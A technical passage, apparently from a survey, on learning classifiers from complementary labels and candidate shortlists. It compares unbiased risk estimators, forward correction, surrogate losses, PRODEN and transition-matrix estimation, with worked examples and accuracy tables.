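Bias is the gap between the ordinary gradient and the gradient averaged over all exclusions, while variance measures how widely the gradients from single exclusions scatter around that average. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the mean squared error was 0.050 for the unbiased estimator and about 0.0002 for the recommended alternative losses, which have some bias but very little variance.

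The comparison of directions is better evidence than the comparison of squared errors, because a small squared error can simply result from small steps. In the four-class example, a gradient of zero would have a squared error of only 0.12, against 6 for the unbiased estimator, yet the model would learn nothing (own calculation). On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent had by far the largest squared error, about 31, but still produced more accurate classifiers than the unbiased estimator. A lesser problem is that the variance listed for the unbiased estimator, 0.101, is twice the total error, although it should be only part of that error. This discrepancy is small next to a 250-fold difference.

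### Forward correction: predicting the exclusion

Forward correction, which Yu and colleagues introduced for complementary labels, adds one fixed layer to an ordinary network that outputs class probabilities. The layer multiplies these probabilities by the transition matrix to get exclusion probabilities. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the exclusion probabilities and the class the annotator ruled out. To classify a new item, the user removes the layer and picks the class with the highest probability.

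With uniform exclusions and K = 4, the layer turns (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if the annotator rules out class 4, and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if the annotator rules out class 1, which the model favours. For the probabilities that led to an estimate of −9.5, the predicted chance of ruling out class 4 is (1 − 0.001)/3 = 0.333, and the loss is 1.100. The loss cannot fall below ln 3 ≈ 1.099, because no class has an exclusion probability above 1/3. Once the excluded class has almost no probability, reducing it further barely lowers the loss.

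Forward correction does not supply the information missing from a single exclusion. The loss also reaches its minimum when the model gives all its probability to class 2, even if class 2 is wrong. The model has to learn whether class 2 is correct from similar items for which annotators ruled it out. Forward correction does remove the reward for memorising exclusions ever more confidently, so these items can have more influence on what the model learns.

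In their own tests with uniform exclusions, Yu and colleagues reached 97.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 86.6% for the 2017 method and 99.1% for ordinary labels. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 73.4%, 41.2% and 90.8%. The 73.4% required the true transition matrix. When they estimated the matrix using a few labelled images per class, accuracy fell to 43.0% with the same exclusions.

### Surrogate complementary losses

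Chou and colleagues placed forward correction in a wider family, which they call surrogate complementary losses. These losses reverse the order of two steps in the unbiased estimator. The estimator first replaces the zero-one loss with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, then rewrites the smooth loss in terms of exclusions, which creates the large negative term.

They instead rewrite the zero-one loss first. Under the uniform assumption, a classifier's true error rate is K − 1 times the probability that its answer is the excluded class. They can therefore minimise a complementary zero-one loss, which is 1 if the model answers with the excluded class and 0 otherwise. They then replace this loss with a smooth function that increases with p, the probability the model gives to the excluded class. Besides forward correction, they tested −ln(1 − p), which Kim and colleagues had used for noisy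 labels in 2019, and e^p.

The table compares these losses for the two sets of probabilities used above, with class 4 ruled out (own calculation):

| Loss | Class 4 has probability 0.1 | Class 4 has probability 0.001 | Limit as it approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk estimator | 0.36 | −9.5 | No lower limit |
| Forward correction | 1.204 | 1.100 | 1.099 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0 |
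| e^p | 1.105 | 1.001 | 1 |

These losses also give much more stable gradients. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the gradient of −ln(1 − p) for the four scores is about (−0.08, −0.01, −0.01, 0.10). A gradient step raises the score of class 1 most, because the model already favours class 1 among the remaining classes. If class 1 is correct, the cosine similarity between this gradient and the ordinary one is 0.70, against 0.14 for the unbiased estimator (own calculation). The lower variance comes with bias, because these losses reinforce the model's mistake when it favours a wrong class that the annotator did not rule out.

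Chou and colleagues then trained classifiers on uniform exclusions for 300 epochs. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, while ResNet and DenseNet are two types of deep image network. Test accuracies in percent included:

| Data and model | Unbiased | Non-negative | Gradient ascent | Forward | −ln(1 − p) | e^p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 85.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
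| MNIST, one hidden layer | 80.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 92.5 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, one hidden layer | 54.3 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.4 |

The unbiased estimator did little better than chance (10%) with ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its two corrections helped the flexible models but made the linear MNIST classifier worse. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate losses beat gradient ascent, the better correction, by 9.7 to 13.5 points. Their advantage was less consistent on the simpler images, where gradient ascent slightly beat forward correction in both one-hidden-layer tests.

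Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. With uniform exclusions, forward correction's loss is −ln((1 − p)/(K − 1)), which equals −ln(1 − p) plus the constant ln(K − 1). The constant does not change the gradient, so forward correction and minimizing −ln(1 − p) should train identical classifiers. Their results match for the linear model but differ by 12 points on Kuzushiji-MNIST with a hidden layer. That gap must come from something other than the losses, such as random variation, the learning rate or details of the code.

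### Reduction to probability estimates

Lin and Lin (2023), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, train a model to predict the probability that each class is the one ruled out. This is an ordinary prediction problem with the ruled-out class as its target. A separate decoding step then chooses the class whose row of the transition matrix is closest to the predicted probabilities.

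Suppose a model predicts exclusion probabilities of (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). With uniform exclusions, the row for class 1 is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its absolute differences from the prediction add up to 0.2. For each of the other classes they add up to 0.6, so the rule chooses class 1 (own calculation). In the uniform case, it always chooses the class with the lowest exclusion probability.

*Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* describes three versions. The first predicts the exclusion probabilities directly, without using the transition matrix during training. The second passes class probabilities through a fixed transition matrix, as forward correction does. The third starts with such a matrix and adjusts it during training, in case the initial matrix is inaccurate. The second is so similar to forward correction that the two should have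 nearly the same accuracy.

Separating prediction from decoding also makes validation easier, because developers can check predicted exclusions against held-out exclusions without any ordinary labels. But a good score shows only that the exclusion probabilities are accurate, and converting them into class probabilities can magnify small errors.

### When each method recovers the best classifier

The unbiased risk estimator needs a known, invertible transition matrix, because its formula contains the inverse. The matrix is invertible if each set of exclusion probabilities corresponds to only one set of class probabilities. Chou and colleagues give the general version, in which the loss for ruled-out class ȳ is a weighted sum of the ordinary losses, with weights from row ȳ of the inverse matrix. For uniform exclusions, the weight is 1 − (K − 1) for class ȳ and 1 for every other class, which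 gives the formula above. With enough data, minimising the estimate finds the best classifier in the model family, even if no model in that family is perfect.

Forward correction's loss measures how well the model predicts exclusions, so it does not estimate the true risk. Yu and colleagues proved that minimising this loss still gives the best classifier if the matrix is invertible and the model can represent the true class probabilities. The loss must also reward accurate probabilities, as cross-entropy and squared error do.

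An invertible matrix is sufficient but not always necessary. Yu and colleagues generated exclusions for MNIST with a matrix that had no inverse and reached 98.65% accuracy, compared with 98.63% for an invertible one. Most digits clearly belong to one class, so their exclusion probabilities should match a single row of the matrix. The learner can identify that row if it is not a weighted average of the others (own reasoning). Ambiguous items are harder because, without an inverse, different mixtures of classes can produce the same exclusion probabilities.

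Forward correction without an inverse can fail even if annotators rule out every class at least some of the time, contrary to what Yu and colleagues suggest. For example, annotators might answer "not neurological" or "not digestive" equally often for both cardiovascular and respiratory records, and "not cardiovascular" or "not respiratory" equally often for neurological and digestive records. These annotators rule out every field, but no amount of such data can separate cardiovascular records from respiratory ones (own example).

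The same reasoning applies to the reduction to probability estimates. If every item clearly belongs to one class and the exclusion probabilities are exact, the decoding step needs only a known matrix with no two identical rows. For ambiguous items, an invertible matrix lets the learner recover all the class probabilities and choose the largest (own derivation). Wang and colleagues write that methods of this kind, including those of Chou and of Lin and Lin, still need the uniform assumption for their guarantees. The weaker condition derived here applies when the learner knows the matrix.

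With surrogate complementary losses, what the classifier learns depends on the smooth function used. If exclusions are uniform, −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the ruled-out class, has the same guarantee as forward correction because the two losses differ only by a constant. The exponential loss distorts the class probabilities but keeps their order. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the predictions that minimize it are about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.02, so the classifier still chooses class 1 (own calculation).

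Even the uniform matrix, which is invertible for more than one class, magnifies errors more when inverted as the number of classes K grows. A class's probability p and its exclusion probability q are related by p = 1 − (K − 1)q, so an error of 0.01 in q becomes an error of 0.03 in p for four classes and 0.99 for 100. With 100 classes, annotators never rule out the correct class of a clear image and rule out each wrong class about 1% of the time, so the learner has to distinguish a rate of 0 from a rate of about 1%.

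The unbiased estimator is still useful for checking classifiers trained by other methods. If a ten-class model predicts the ruled-out class for 5% of 5,000 validation images, its estimated error rate is 9 × 5% = 45%. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary labels (own calculation). This is precise enough to reject a poor model, but often not precise enough to choose between similar ones.

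Ishida and colleagues got mixed results when they used the unbiased estimator for validation, to choose the settings and stopping point for forward correction. Accuracy was higher than with forward correction's own loss on Kuzushiji-MNIST (65.4% against 62.0%), lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images (73.5% against 77.5%), and the same on CIFAR-10 (30.8%).

### Accuracy with ideal uniform labels

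The most recent broad comparison is in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, which includes tests on error-free, uniformly drawn exclusions. All the methods used a ResNet-34 network and trained for 300 epochs, with three runs each. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The last row contains the accuracies that Yu and colleagues obtained with ordinary labels:

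| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative estimator | 47.3% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Forward correction | 65.0% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Probability estimates, fixed matrix | 65.0% | 20.7% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Probability estimates, adjustable matrix | 57.9% | 20.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Probability estimates, no matrix in training | 54.4% | 12.0% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
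| Random guessing | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary labels | 90.8% | – | 69.6% | 63.3% |

The row for ordinary labels gives only an approximate upper bound, because Yu and colleagues used different training settings and a smaller network, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The methods in the 2026 comparison also relied on a transition matrix estimated from five labelled images per class, so the matrix may not have been exact, even though the exclusions were ideal.

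Accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on training details. With uniform exclusions, published accuracies for forward correction include 30.8% in 2019, 50.6% and 54.6% in 2020, 65.0% in 2026 and 73.4% in Yu and colleagues' original paper. The studies use different networks, optimisers and ways of choosing the final model, so rankings are more trustworthy within one study than across several. Even the highest accuracy is about 17 points below that achieved with ordinary labels.

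With 100 classes, all of these methods fall far short of training on ordinary labels. The best accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 5.9%, against 69.6% for ordinary labels. Yu and colleagues found in 2018 that neither their method nor the 2017 one could learn from uniform exclusions on this data set. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each wrong class is ruled out for only about five images of any given class.

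## What if the expert can narrow the answer to a shortlist?

A shortlist can give a learner far more information than a single exclusion. If annotators left ten candidates for each CIFAR-100 image, with the nine wrong ones chosen at random, they would rule out each wrong class for about 455 of the 500 images in any one class, compared with about five if they excluded one wrong class per image at random (own calculation). Real shortlists are rarely this random, because the classes an expert finds hardest to rule out tend to stay on the list together.

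### The ambiguity degree

Cour and colleagues introduced a measure of this problem. The ambiguity degree γ is the highest probability that one particular wrong class appears on the shortlist alongside the true one:

γ = max P(z is on the shortlist | x, y)

The maximum covers every item x, its true class y and every wrong class z. If γ is 0, every shortlist contains only the true class. If γ is 1, the same wrong class always appears with the true class on the shortlist for at least one kind of item.

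Suppose the doctors at the hospital never separate cardiovascular from respiratory illness, so a shortlist contains both fields or neither. Heart failure and pneumonia records then get the same two candidates. A classifier that labels all of them "respiratory" fits every shortlist, although it is wrong about every heart patient. A classifier that swaps the two fields also fits every shortlist, although it is wrong about all of these patients. More records don't help, because each one comes with the same pair.

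Below 1, the shortlists expose some of the mistakes. Cour and colleagues proved that

observed error ≤ true error ≤ observed error / (1 − γ)

where the observed error is the share of answers that fall outside the shortlist. If shortlists have a fixed length of N, γ is at least (N − 1)/(K − 1), which it reaches when the wrong candidates are chosen uniformly. With four fields and two candidates, γ can be as low as 1/3, so a classifier that contradicts 4% of the shortlists has a true error of at most 6% (own calculation).

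*Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* turns this into a number of training examples. Liu and Dietterich studied a learner that picks the rule with the fewest answers outside the shortlists, in the realizable case. They proved that γ < 1 is enough for such a learner to succeed. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic term, the number of examples in their guarantee is proportional to 1/θ, where θ = ln(2/(1 + γ)). The next table applies both results to shortlists with uniformly chosen wrong candidates (own calculation):

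| Classes | Candidates left | γ | True error is at most the observed error times | Examples needed, relative to ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.89 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 99 | 137 |

In the last row, the expert rules out one of 100 classes for each example. The guarantee then requires 137 times as many examples as with ordinary labels. This is far fewer than the 9,801 times implied by the earlier error bound, but the guarantee applies only if a perfect rule exists.

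Because γ depends on the worst kind of item, a few difficult cases can raise it to 1. If doctors leave "cardiovascular" on every shortlist for strokes that resemble heart attacks, γ is 1 even if they rule it out for all other neurological records. Cour and colleagues therefore show that one can set aside a small share δ of items by adding δ to the bound on the true error. Suppose these strokes make up 5% of records and γ is 0.2 for the rest. If the classifier picks a class outside the shortlist for 4% of records, its true error is at most 4%/0.8 + 5% = 10% (own calculation).

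An ambiguity degree of 1 doesn't always prevent learning. Liu and Dietterich point out that a wrong candidate that is always on the shortlist does no harm if none of the rules under consideration would choose it for those items. Learning is impossible for their learner if one of those rules makes real mistakes but always picks an answer on the shortlist. With photographs whose captions list everyone present, learning is possible if no two people always appear together and the faces are independent of each other once their names are known.

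When an item's class is uncertain, the most probable class must also be the one that appears most often on the shortlists. If 60% of similar records are neurological but doctors nearly always keep "cardiovascular" on the shortlist as a precaution, no algorithm can discover the 60% from the shortlists alone.

### Averaging over the candidates

The simplest training method treats every candidate as correct and averages the losses. With cross-entropy, this penalizes the model for favoring one candidate over the others. Suppose the respiratory, neurological and digestive fields remain. A model that gives each a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1.10. If it gives 0.98 to neurological and 0.01 to each of the others, its average loss is 3.08, even if neurological is correct (own calculation).

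Cour and colleagues instead average the candidates' scores before applying the loss, and separately penalise high scores for excluded classes. Scores of 2 for the right class and −1 for a wrong candidate are then acceptable, because their average is positive. On 16 episodes of the television series *Lost*, with shortlists from the screenplay, the method's error in naming characters was 6% with 8 possible names and 13% with 32.

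Another solution is to keep the simple average but use a bounded loss, meaning one with an upper limit. One such loss, the mean absolute error, is 2 − 2p for a candidate with probability p. In the example above, its average over the three candidates is 1.33 for both the undecided and the confident model (own calculation), so other records can determine which candidate the model prefers. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* that averages of bounded losses are robust if the true class sufficiently dominates the other candidates, whereas averages of unbounded losses such as cross-entropy may not be. In their experiments, averaging with a bounded variant of cross-entropy often matched a leading method that tries to identify the true class, and did better when some shortlists omitted the true class.

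### Identifying the true class during training

That leading method is PRODEN, short for "progressive identification", which Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, developed from the idea that only the true candidate should count. Their ideal loss for a shortlist is the smallest loss among its candidates. Minimising it directly is risky, because a model that initially prefers a wrong candidate may keep training on that candidate until the end. PRODEN therefore gives each candidate a weight, starting with equal weights and then using the model's own probabilities:

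new weight of candidate j = p(j) / (sum of p over all candidates)

Take the patient record from the beginning, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. A doctor has ruled out the cardiovascular field, which leaves three candidates with a total probability of 0.9. The new weight for neurological is 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. With cross-entropy, training pushes each score in proportion to the weight minus the probability (own calculation):

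| Field | Model's probability | Starting weight | Push on the score | New weight | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular (ruled out) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Respiratory | 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.13 | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| Neurological | 0.6 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| Digestive | 0.1 | 0.33 | +0.23 | 0.11 | +0.01 |

With equal weights, training would lower the neurological score, since the model already gives that field more than a third of the probability. The update raises the score instead, and the weighted loss falls from 1.47 to 0.95.

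If the model had given the 0.6 to the respiratory field, the update would favour that field in the same way. Only similar records whose shortlists omit "respiratory" can correct that mistake, and an ambiguity degree (γ) below 1 ensures that such shortlists occur. PRODEN also relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn frequent patterns before they memorise individual labels. Its theoretical guarantee covers the smallest-loss criterion, which the weights only approximate. If γ < 1 and each item belongs to one class with certainty, minimising that criterion with cross-entropy or squared error gives the same classifier as ordinary labels would.

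A much simpler loss, the negative logarithm of the candidates' total probability, produces exactly the pushes in the last column (own derivation). When only one class is ruled out, this is the surrogate loss −ln(1 − p) from the previous section. The published PRODEN algorithm computes the loss before it updates the weights, so it uses each item's weights from the previous pass through the data. Apart from this delay, PRODEN and the simpler loss train a network identically.

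### Modelling how the shortlist arises

Other methods model how the shortlists are produced. In *A Conditional Multinomial Mixture Model for Superset Label Learning*, Liu and Dietterich (2012) chose the model that makes the observed shortlists most probable. This requires assumptions about the probability of each shortlist given the true class.

A transition matrix with one column for each possible shortlist can express these probabilities. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, give an example with three classes in which each wrong class joins the list independently with probability p. If p is 0.3, the list contains only the true class with probability 0.49, the true class and one particular wrong class with probability 0.21, and all three classes with probability 0.09. A learner that knows the matrix can recover the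 true class probabilities unless p = 1, when every list contains all three classes. But with ten classes the matrix needs 1,022 columns, even without the empty list and the full one, so a project can rarely estimate every entry.

*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) avoids the estimation by assuming that the full list of classes never occurs and that all other shortlists containing the true class are equally likely, each with probability 1/(2^(K−1) − 1). For a neurological record there are seven such lists. One contains only the correct field, three add one wrong field and three add two. Each wrong field appears on three of the seven, so γ is 3/7 (own calculation). Under this assumption, one of the paper's two methods weights the candidates' losses by their relative probabilities. If the weights use the true probabilities, the weighted loss equals the ordinary risk on average.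 The other method minimises the negative logarithm of the candidates' total probability.

Doctors usually leave longer lists for obscure cases than for clear ones, but Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, showed that this doesn't have to matter. They call partial labels proper if

P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) for every class y in the shortlist S, and 0 for every other class

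The function C can take any form, so it can differ from record to record, but for a given record the probability of a list must not depend on which of its candidates is correct. The probability of seeing the list is then C(x, S) times the sum of the candidates' class probabilities. Taking the logarithm separates C from that sum, so a learner can maximise the likelihood of the lists without knowing C (own derivation). Special cases include uniform complementary labels, the equal-probability model above, and lists that each wrong class joins independently with the same fixed probability.

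Wu and colleagues note that their algorithm is in practice the same as PRODEN and the weighting method of *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*. PRODEN's derivation assumes that the input determines the class, *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* assumes that every shortlist containing the right class is equally likely, and Wu and colleagues assume only properness. The exact result weights classes by their true probabilities, but the algorithm has to use the model's estimates.

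Properness fails if doctors are more cautious with one illness than with another. Suppose a record is equally likely to describe a stroke or a heart attack, and doctors leave both fields on the list for 40% of strokes but only 5% of heart attacks. When a list contains both fields, the probability of a stroke is then 0.40/0.45 ≈ 89% (own calculation), but a method that assumes properness still treats the two illnesses as equally likely.

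In *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning*, Fuchs and Klein (2025) estimate the distribution over true classes directly. One network predicts it from the item and its shortlist, and another learns to reconstruct items from their classes. Part of the reconstruction network can start training without labels. Compared with nine alternatives, the method had the highest accuracy in most of the settings they tested.

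### When the shortlist depends on the item

Many methods perform well on shortlists whose wrong classes were added at random, but the wrong classes on a real shortlist usually resemble the item. In *Reduction-Based Pseudo-Label Generation for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that models overfit these classes because the item's features support them. If a method then uses the model's predictions to refine the shortlist, it reinforces the error.

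A wrong class is hard to detect when its true probability is close to that of the right class. If each of the model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the model can rank a wrong class first whenever the true gap is less than 0.2. For example, true probabilities of 0.50 and 0.35 could come out as 0.42 and 0.44. More shortlists drawn uniformly at random would help with such an item because some of them would omit the wrong class, but shortlists that depend on the item may include it every time.

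The remedy is an auxiliary network with one branch per class, each trained without that class. The branch without "cardiovascular" chooses among the other fields, so that candidate cannot skew its prediction. The method combines the branches' predictions into new training targets for the main model. But it learns how to weight the branches from a validation set with ordinary labels, so a project cannot use it if nobody can name the right class.

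### Several exclusions for the same item

Feng and colleagues compare two ways to use several complementary labels for one item. The first splits "not cardiovascular, not respiratory" into two training examples with one exclusion each, then applies any method for single exclusions. The second keeps both exclusions in one example.

Feng and colleagues argue that splitting dilutes the information. Together, the two exclusions leave two candidates, so the right field is half of them. After splitting, each example has three candidates, and the right field is only a third of them. In general, splitting j exclusions lowers the right field's share from 1/(K − j) to 1/(K − 1).

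To treat the excluded classes jointly, they derived an unbiased risk estimator. It adds the losses for all remaining classes and subtracts (K − 1 − j)/j times the losses for the excluded ones, where K is the total number of classes and j is the number excluded. With ten classes, this factor falls from 8 for one exclusion to 0.8 for five and 0 for nine, so excluding more classes makes the estimate less prone to the large negative values that cause overfitting.

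The joint formula equals the average of the single-exclusion formulas over the item's exclusions (own derivation). With this estimator, splitting an item into one copy per exclusion therefore loses nothing if the copies' weights sum to 1. If each copy has full weight, an item with three exclusions counts three times as much as an item with one. Clear cases would then dominate the training, because their shorter shortlists mean more exclusions.

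The difference is more fundamental for logarithmic losses. Suppose a model gives each of two excluded fields a probability of 0.45. The joint loss is −ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.30, while the two separate losses are −ln(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.60 each, or 1.20 in total. If the probabilities are 0.05 each, the joint and split losses are almost equal, at 0.105 and 0.103 (own calculation). Joint treatment matters most when a model gives substantial probability to several excluded classes. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, joint treatment outperformed splitting, which also worked well.

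### Simple and complicated methods compared

The broadest comparison of these methods is PLENCH, a benchmark with 27 algorithms and 11 data sets. Wang, Wu and colleagues built it for *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) after finding that published rankings were inconsistent. Two earlier papers had ranked the same algorithms differently, despite using the same networks and data.

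Nine of the data sets are tables of features, and two are versions of CIFAR-10 with shortlists from human annotators. The "aggregate" version combines the selections of all annotators for each image, while the "vaguest" version uses the longest list from any one annotator and omits the true class more often. The next table gives a selection of test accuracies in percent, with settings chosen using only the shortlists. DIRK and ABLE are more complicated methods that add strong regularisation or representation learning:

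| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0 | 75.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| DIRK | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| ABLE | 85.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| Averaging, bounded cross-entropy | 74.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| −ln(candidates' total probability) | 80.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 | 68.8 |
| Forward correction | 81.2 | 70.0 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
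| Exponential loss for several exclusions | 10.0 | 63.9 | 10.0 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 35.6 |

Of all the algorithms tested, PRODEN, DIRK, ABLE and averaging each came first in one of the four columns. PRODEN, DIRK and ABLE each average 78.6% over the four columns (own calculation), so the more complex methods brought no overall gain here. DIRK's lead of almost five points on the vaguest lists disappeared when the network changed from ResNet to DenseNet. On tabular data, PRODEN was strong in most cases, and early methods for single exclusions, such as forward correction, also did well.

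Averaging with a bounded loss scored 8 to 12 points below PRODEN on the aggregate lists and slightly above it on the vaguest ones. This only partly supports the earlier finding that this method matches PRODEN on accurate lists and beats it on faulty ones. Three algorithms designed for lists that may omit the true class all scored below PRODEN on the vaguest lists.

PRODEN also beat the loss based on the candidates' total probability by about 3 to 5 points, although the two should differ only in the delay of the weights. Either the delay helps or the training details differ. The data sets are fairly small and the networks simple, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

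### Questions about random groups of classes

The unbiased estimator that Su and colleagues use for questions about random groups of m classes follows from an exact formula for the risk:

R(f) = m × (average loss after "yes") − (m − 1) × (average loss after "no")

where the loss for each item is the average over the m classes in the question. After a "yes", that average contains the loss for the true class and m − 1 losses for wrong classes. Multiplying by m gives the true loss plus m − 1 typical wrong-class losses. After a "no", every class in the question is wrong, so these answers show how large a typical wrong-class loss is and the formula can subtract it.

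For the patient record above, the cross-entropy losses are 2.30, 1.61, 0.51 and 2.30, and the correct field is neurological. With m = 2, the average loss is 1.29 after a "yes" and 2.07 after a "no". The formula gives 2 × 1.29 − 2.07 = 0.51, which is the true loss (own calculation).

The accuracy of the uncorrected estimator depends strongly on the loss. On the house-number images with groups of seven classes, accuracy fell to 40.1% with another loss but reached 94.5% with the mean absolute error, 2 − 2p. With the mean absolute error, the average after a "yes" is at least 2 − 2/m and the average after a "no" is at most 2, so the estimate cannot be negative (own derivation). Su and colleagues say only that negative values are less of a problem with this loss.

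They also converted each answer into a shortlist and trained PRODEN on these shortlists. Across 18 combinations of data set and group size, their estimator with the mean absolute error beat PRODEN by more than one point in five cases and trailed it by more than one point in five others (own count). Despite their caution about separating the "yes" and "no" answers, the converted shortlists are proper, because a list has the same probability whichever of its candidates is correct (own derivation). The conversion therefore does not undermine the theoretical guarantee.

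When m = 1, a "yes" to "is it class k?" is a full label, with no wrong-class losses to subtract, so the formula does not use the "no" answers. With ten classes, the formula, though unbiased, discards 90% of the answers.

The "no" answers are worth keeping. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of items and a project asks 5,000 such questions about ten classes. The roughly 500 "yes" answers estimate the error rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 4,500 "no" answers, used with the formula for single exclusions, give a separate unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error to 1.0 points (own calculation). Adding exclusions to ordinary labels also improved training in the early experiment with 25 letters. Maximising the likelihood of the answers uses both kinds, with a loss of −ln p for a "yes" and −ln(1 − p) for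 a "no", where p is the model's probability for the class in the question.

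## Does it matter which wrong class is ruled out?

Annotators who rule out wrong classes in a predictable pattern can give a learner far more information than annotators who rule them out at random. But the learner needs the correct pattern to benefit, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than having no pattern.

Suppose the doctors at the hospital have habits. They usually say "not digestive" about neurological records, "not neurological" about respiratory ones, and so on:

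| True field | Cardiovascular ruled out | Respiratory ruled out | Neurological ruled out | Digestive ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Respiratory | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Neurological | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Digestive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the four fields are equally common, "not digestive" now makes the neurological field 80% likely, whereas an exclusion chosen uniformly at random would leave the three remaining fields equally likely. The average exclusion carries 1.08 bits of information about the right field instead of 0.415 (own calculation). If the doctors always followed their habits, "not digestive" would always mean "neurological" and would be as informative as an ordinary label.

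A learner that wrongly assumes uniform exclusions can estimate class probabilities badly. Suppose 60% of a group of similar records are neurological and 40% are respiratory. The doctors rule out the digestive field for 52% of them, the neurological field for 32%, the cardiovascular field for 10% and the respiratory field for 6%. Forward correction with the right matrix recovers the 60% and 40%. With the uniform matrix, its best fit gives probabilities of about 0.63 for respiratory, 0.38 for cardiovascular and zero for neurological (own calculation).

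Human exclusions show the same effect. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to pick a wrong class from four random options. With 20 classes, forward correction reached 8.0% accuracy using a uniform matrix and 20.3% using the actual one. With ten classes, it reached 34.8% and 38.1%. The results with the actual matrix are optimistic, since the researchers computed it from the true labels of the whole training set. The actual matrix made gradient ascent, which needs the matrix's inverse, less accurate on the 20 classes, where it fell from 10.5% to 6.2%.

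To test whether differences between items of the same class matter, Wang and colleagues replaced the human exclusions with random draws from the measured matrix, which gives how often people ruled out each wrong class for each true class. Accuracy changed by less than four points for every method tested, so the matrix described the human exclusions well enough for these images.

### Estimating the pattern from a few true labels

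To estimate the matrix, Yu and colleagues first train a network on all the exclusions to predict which class annotators will rule out. Then, for each class, they average the network's predictions over five or ten images that certainly belong to that class. If an image certainly shows a cat, its exclusion probabilities are the "cat" row of the matrix. The method needs clear cases because an ambiguous image would blend two rows.

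The true labels show which row of the matrix belongs to which class. If annotators rule out only a few wrong classes for each true class, the matrix has many zeros off the diagonal. Swapping two classes in both the model and the matrix can then leave every predicted exclusion unchanged (own reasoning).

Strong patterns turn out to be easier to estimate and more useful. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Yu and colleagues generated exclusions from the true labels in three ways:

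| Exclusions | True matrix | Estimated matrix | 2017 method, which assumes uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 73.4% | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Uneven, all nine wrong classes possible | 78.8% | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| Only three wrong classes possible per true class | 85.3% | 84.6% | 18.1% |

When every wrong class is equally likely to be ruled out, any two rows of the matrix differ only in the position of their zero, so small estimation errors can hide the difference. The rows differ much more when only three classes can be ruled out for each true class, so using the estimated matrix instead of the true one lowers accuracy by less than one point.

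The same approach has worked for many classes. Yu and colleagues limited the exclusions for each true class to five randomly chosen classes. With estimated matrices, they reached 60.3% on CIFAR-100 and 49.7% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 69.6% and 63.3% with ordinary labels. If the five are equally likely and each class serves as an exclusion equally often, a label carries log2(100/5) ≈ 4.3 bits on CIFAR-100, about 300 times as much as a uniform exclusion (own calculation). But a computer produced these labels by looking up the true class, so a real project would need some other way to create the pattern.

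### One constant per class instead of a matrix

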